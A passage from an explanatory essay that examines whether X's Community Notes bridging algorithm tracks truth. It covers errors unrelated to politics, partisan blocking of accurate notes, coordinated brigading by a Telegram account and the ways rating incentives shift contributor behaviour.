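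Those marks show that contributors defend posts against pointless corrections. They also reject bad notes. Miller and colleagues report that, of human-written notes with enough ratings to judge, 10.4% end up classed as helpful and 9.0% as not helpful. X hides every note until it has broad support, and most never get it. This is the main protection for accurate posts, but it also hides correct notes on false posts.

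### Whether agreement tracks truth

The argument for bridging is that opponents make different mistakes. A left-leaning contributor may overlook an error that flatters the left, but a right-leaning one has a strong motive to look for it. A note that satisfies both has been checked by people with opposing biases, which probably explains much of the accuracy of notes on vaccines.

The argument fails for errors unrelated to politics. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) explains that X gives each contributor a single viewpoint number because a model with more dimensions might fit noise. Suppose a post correctly advises against putting ice on a burn, and a note replies that ice is standard first aid. People on the left and right are about equally likely to believe the note. If 70% of each group approve, it gets the same score as note B and appears under an accurate post. Contributors might look up the answer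 first, but the formula gives no extra weight to those who do.

Citing good sources doesn't solve this problem when the sources are wrong too. If Community Notes had existed in March 2020, a note citing health officials' advice against wearing masks could have won approval from both sides.

A correct note can also fail because one side dislikes it. If 90% of left-leaning contributors and 20% of right-leaning ones had approved a note in the earlier example, it would have scored 0.35 and stayed hidden. DiResta describes a real case from the 2026 Los Angeles mayoral election. An influencer posted screenshots of vote counts changing on the Associated Press (AP) website as proof that officials were rigging the count against Spencer Pratt, and Elon Musk, X's owner, spread the claim. The AP and law enforcement disputed it, and fact-checkers quickly wrote about it. Both people and AI programs proposed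 notes, but none passed.

Such cases may be common in elections. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) reports that NewsGuard found no visible note on 93.1% of the false claims it examined about the November midterms. Partisan opposition is one possible reason, but some of the posts may have had no proposed note, or one that too few people rated.

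Organised groups can exploit the need for agreement. Columbia Journalism Review describes a note correcting the account Shadow of Ezra, which had made an unsupported claim about Jacqueline Kennedy and methamphetamine. The note became visible after about three hours. The account then asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate it unhelpful, and within about a day the note was no longer visible. Reporters found at least twenty similar appeals by this account and another. The timing suggests the campaign worked, although ordinary ratings could also have lowered the note's score.

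Agreement is also weaker evidence when contributors have an incentive to agree. Since September 2022, X has raised contributors' standing when their ratings match a note's final status and lowered it when they don't, and new contributors must reach a certain standing before they can write notes. Alimohammadi and colleagues compared ratings before and after the change. The share of raters in the minority camp fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and those who remained moved closer to the centre. Controversial subjects also attracted relatively fewer notes.

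The researchers think that contributors began to guess the outcome and vote for it. But Musk bought the company that October, which may have changed who took part and how they rated. The researchers compared newcomers with people who had been rating before the change and found that the earlier group shifted more. That makes their explanation more likely but doesn't rule out a reaction to the new owner.

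One proposal is to give more weight to contributors whose ratings are consistent after the model accounts for their viewpoint and generosity, even if they often disagree with the majority. This method predicted new ratings better than X's. But a contributor can be consistently wrong, and the test measured how well the method predicted ratings, which could improve without the notes becoming more accurate.
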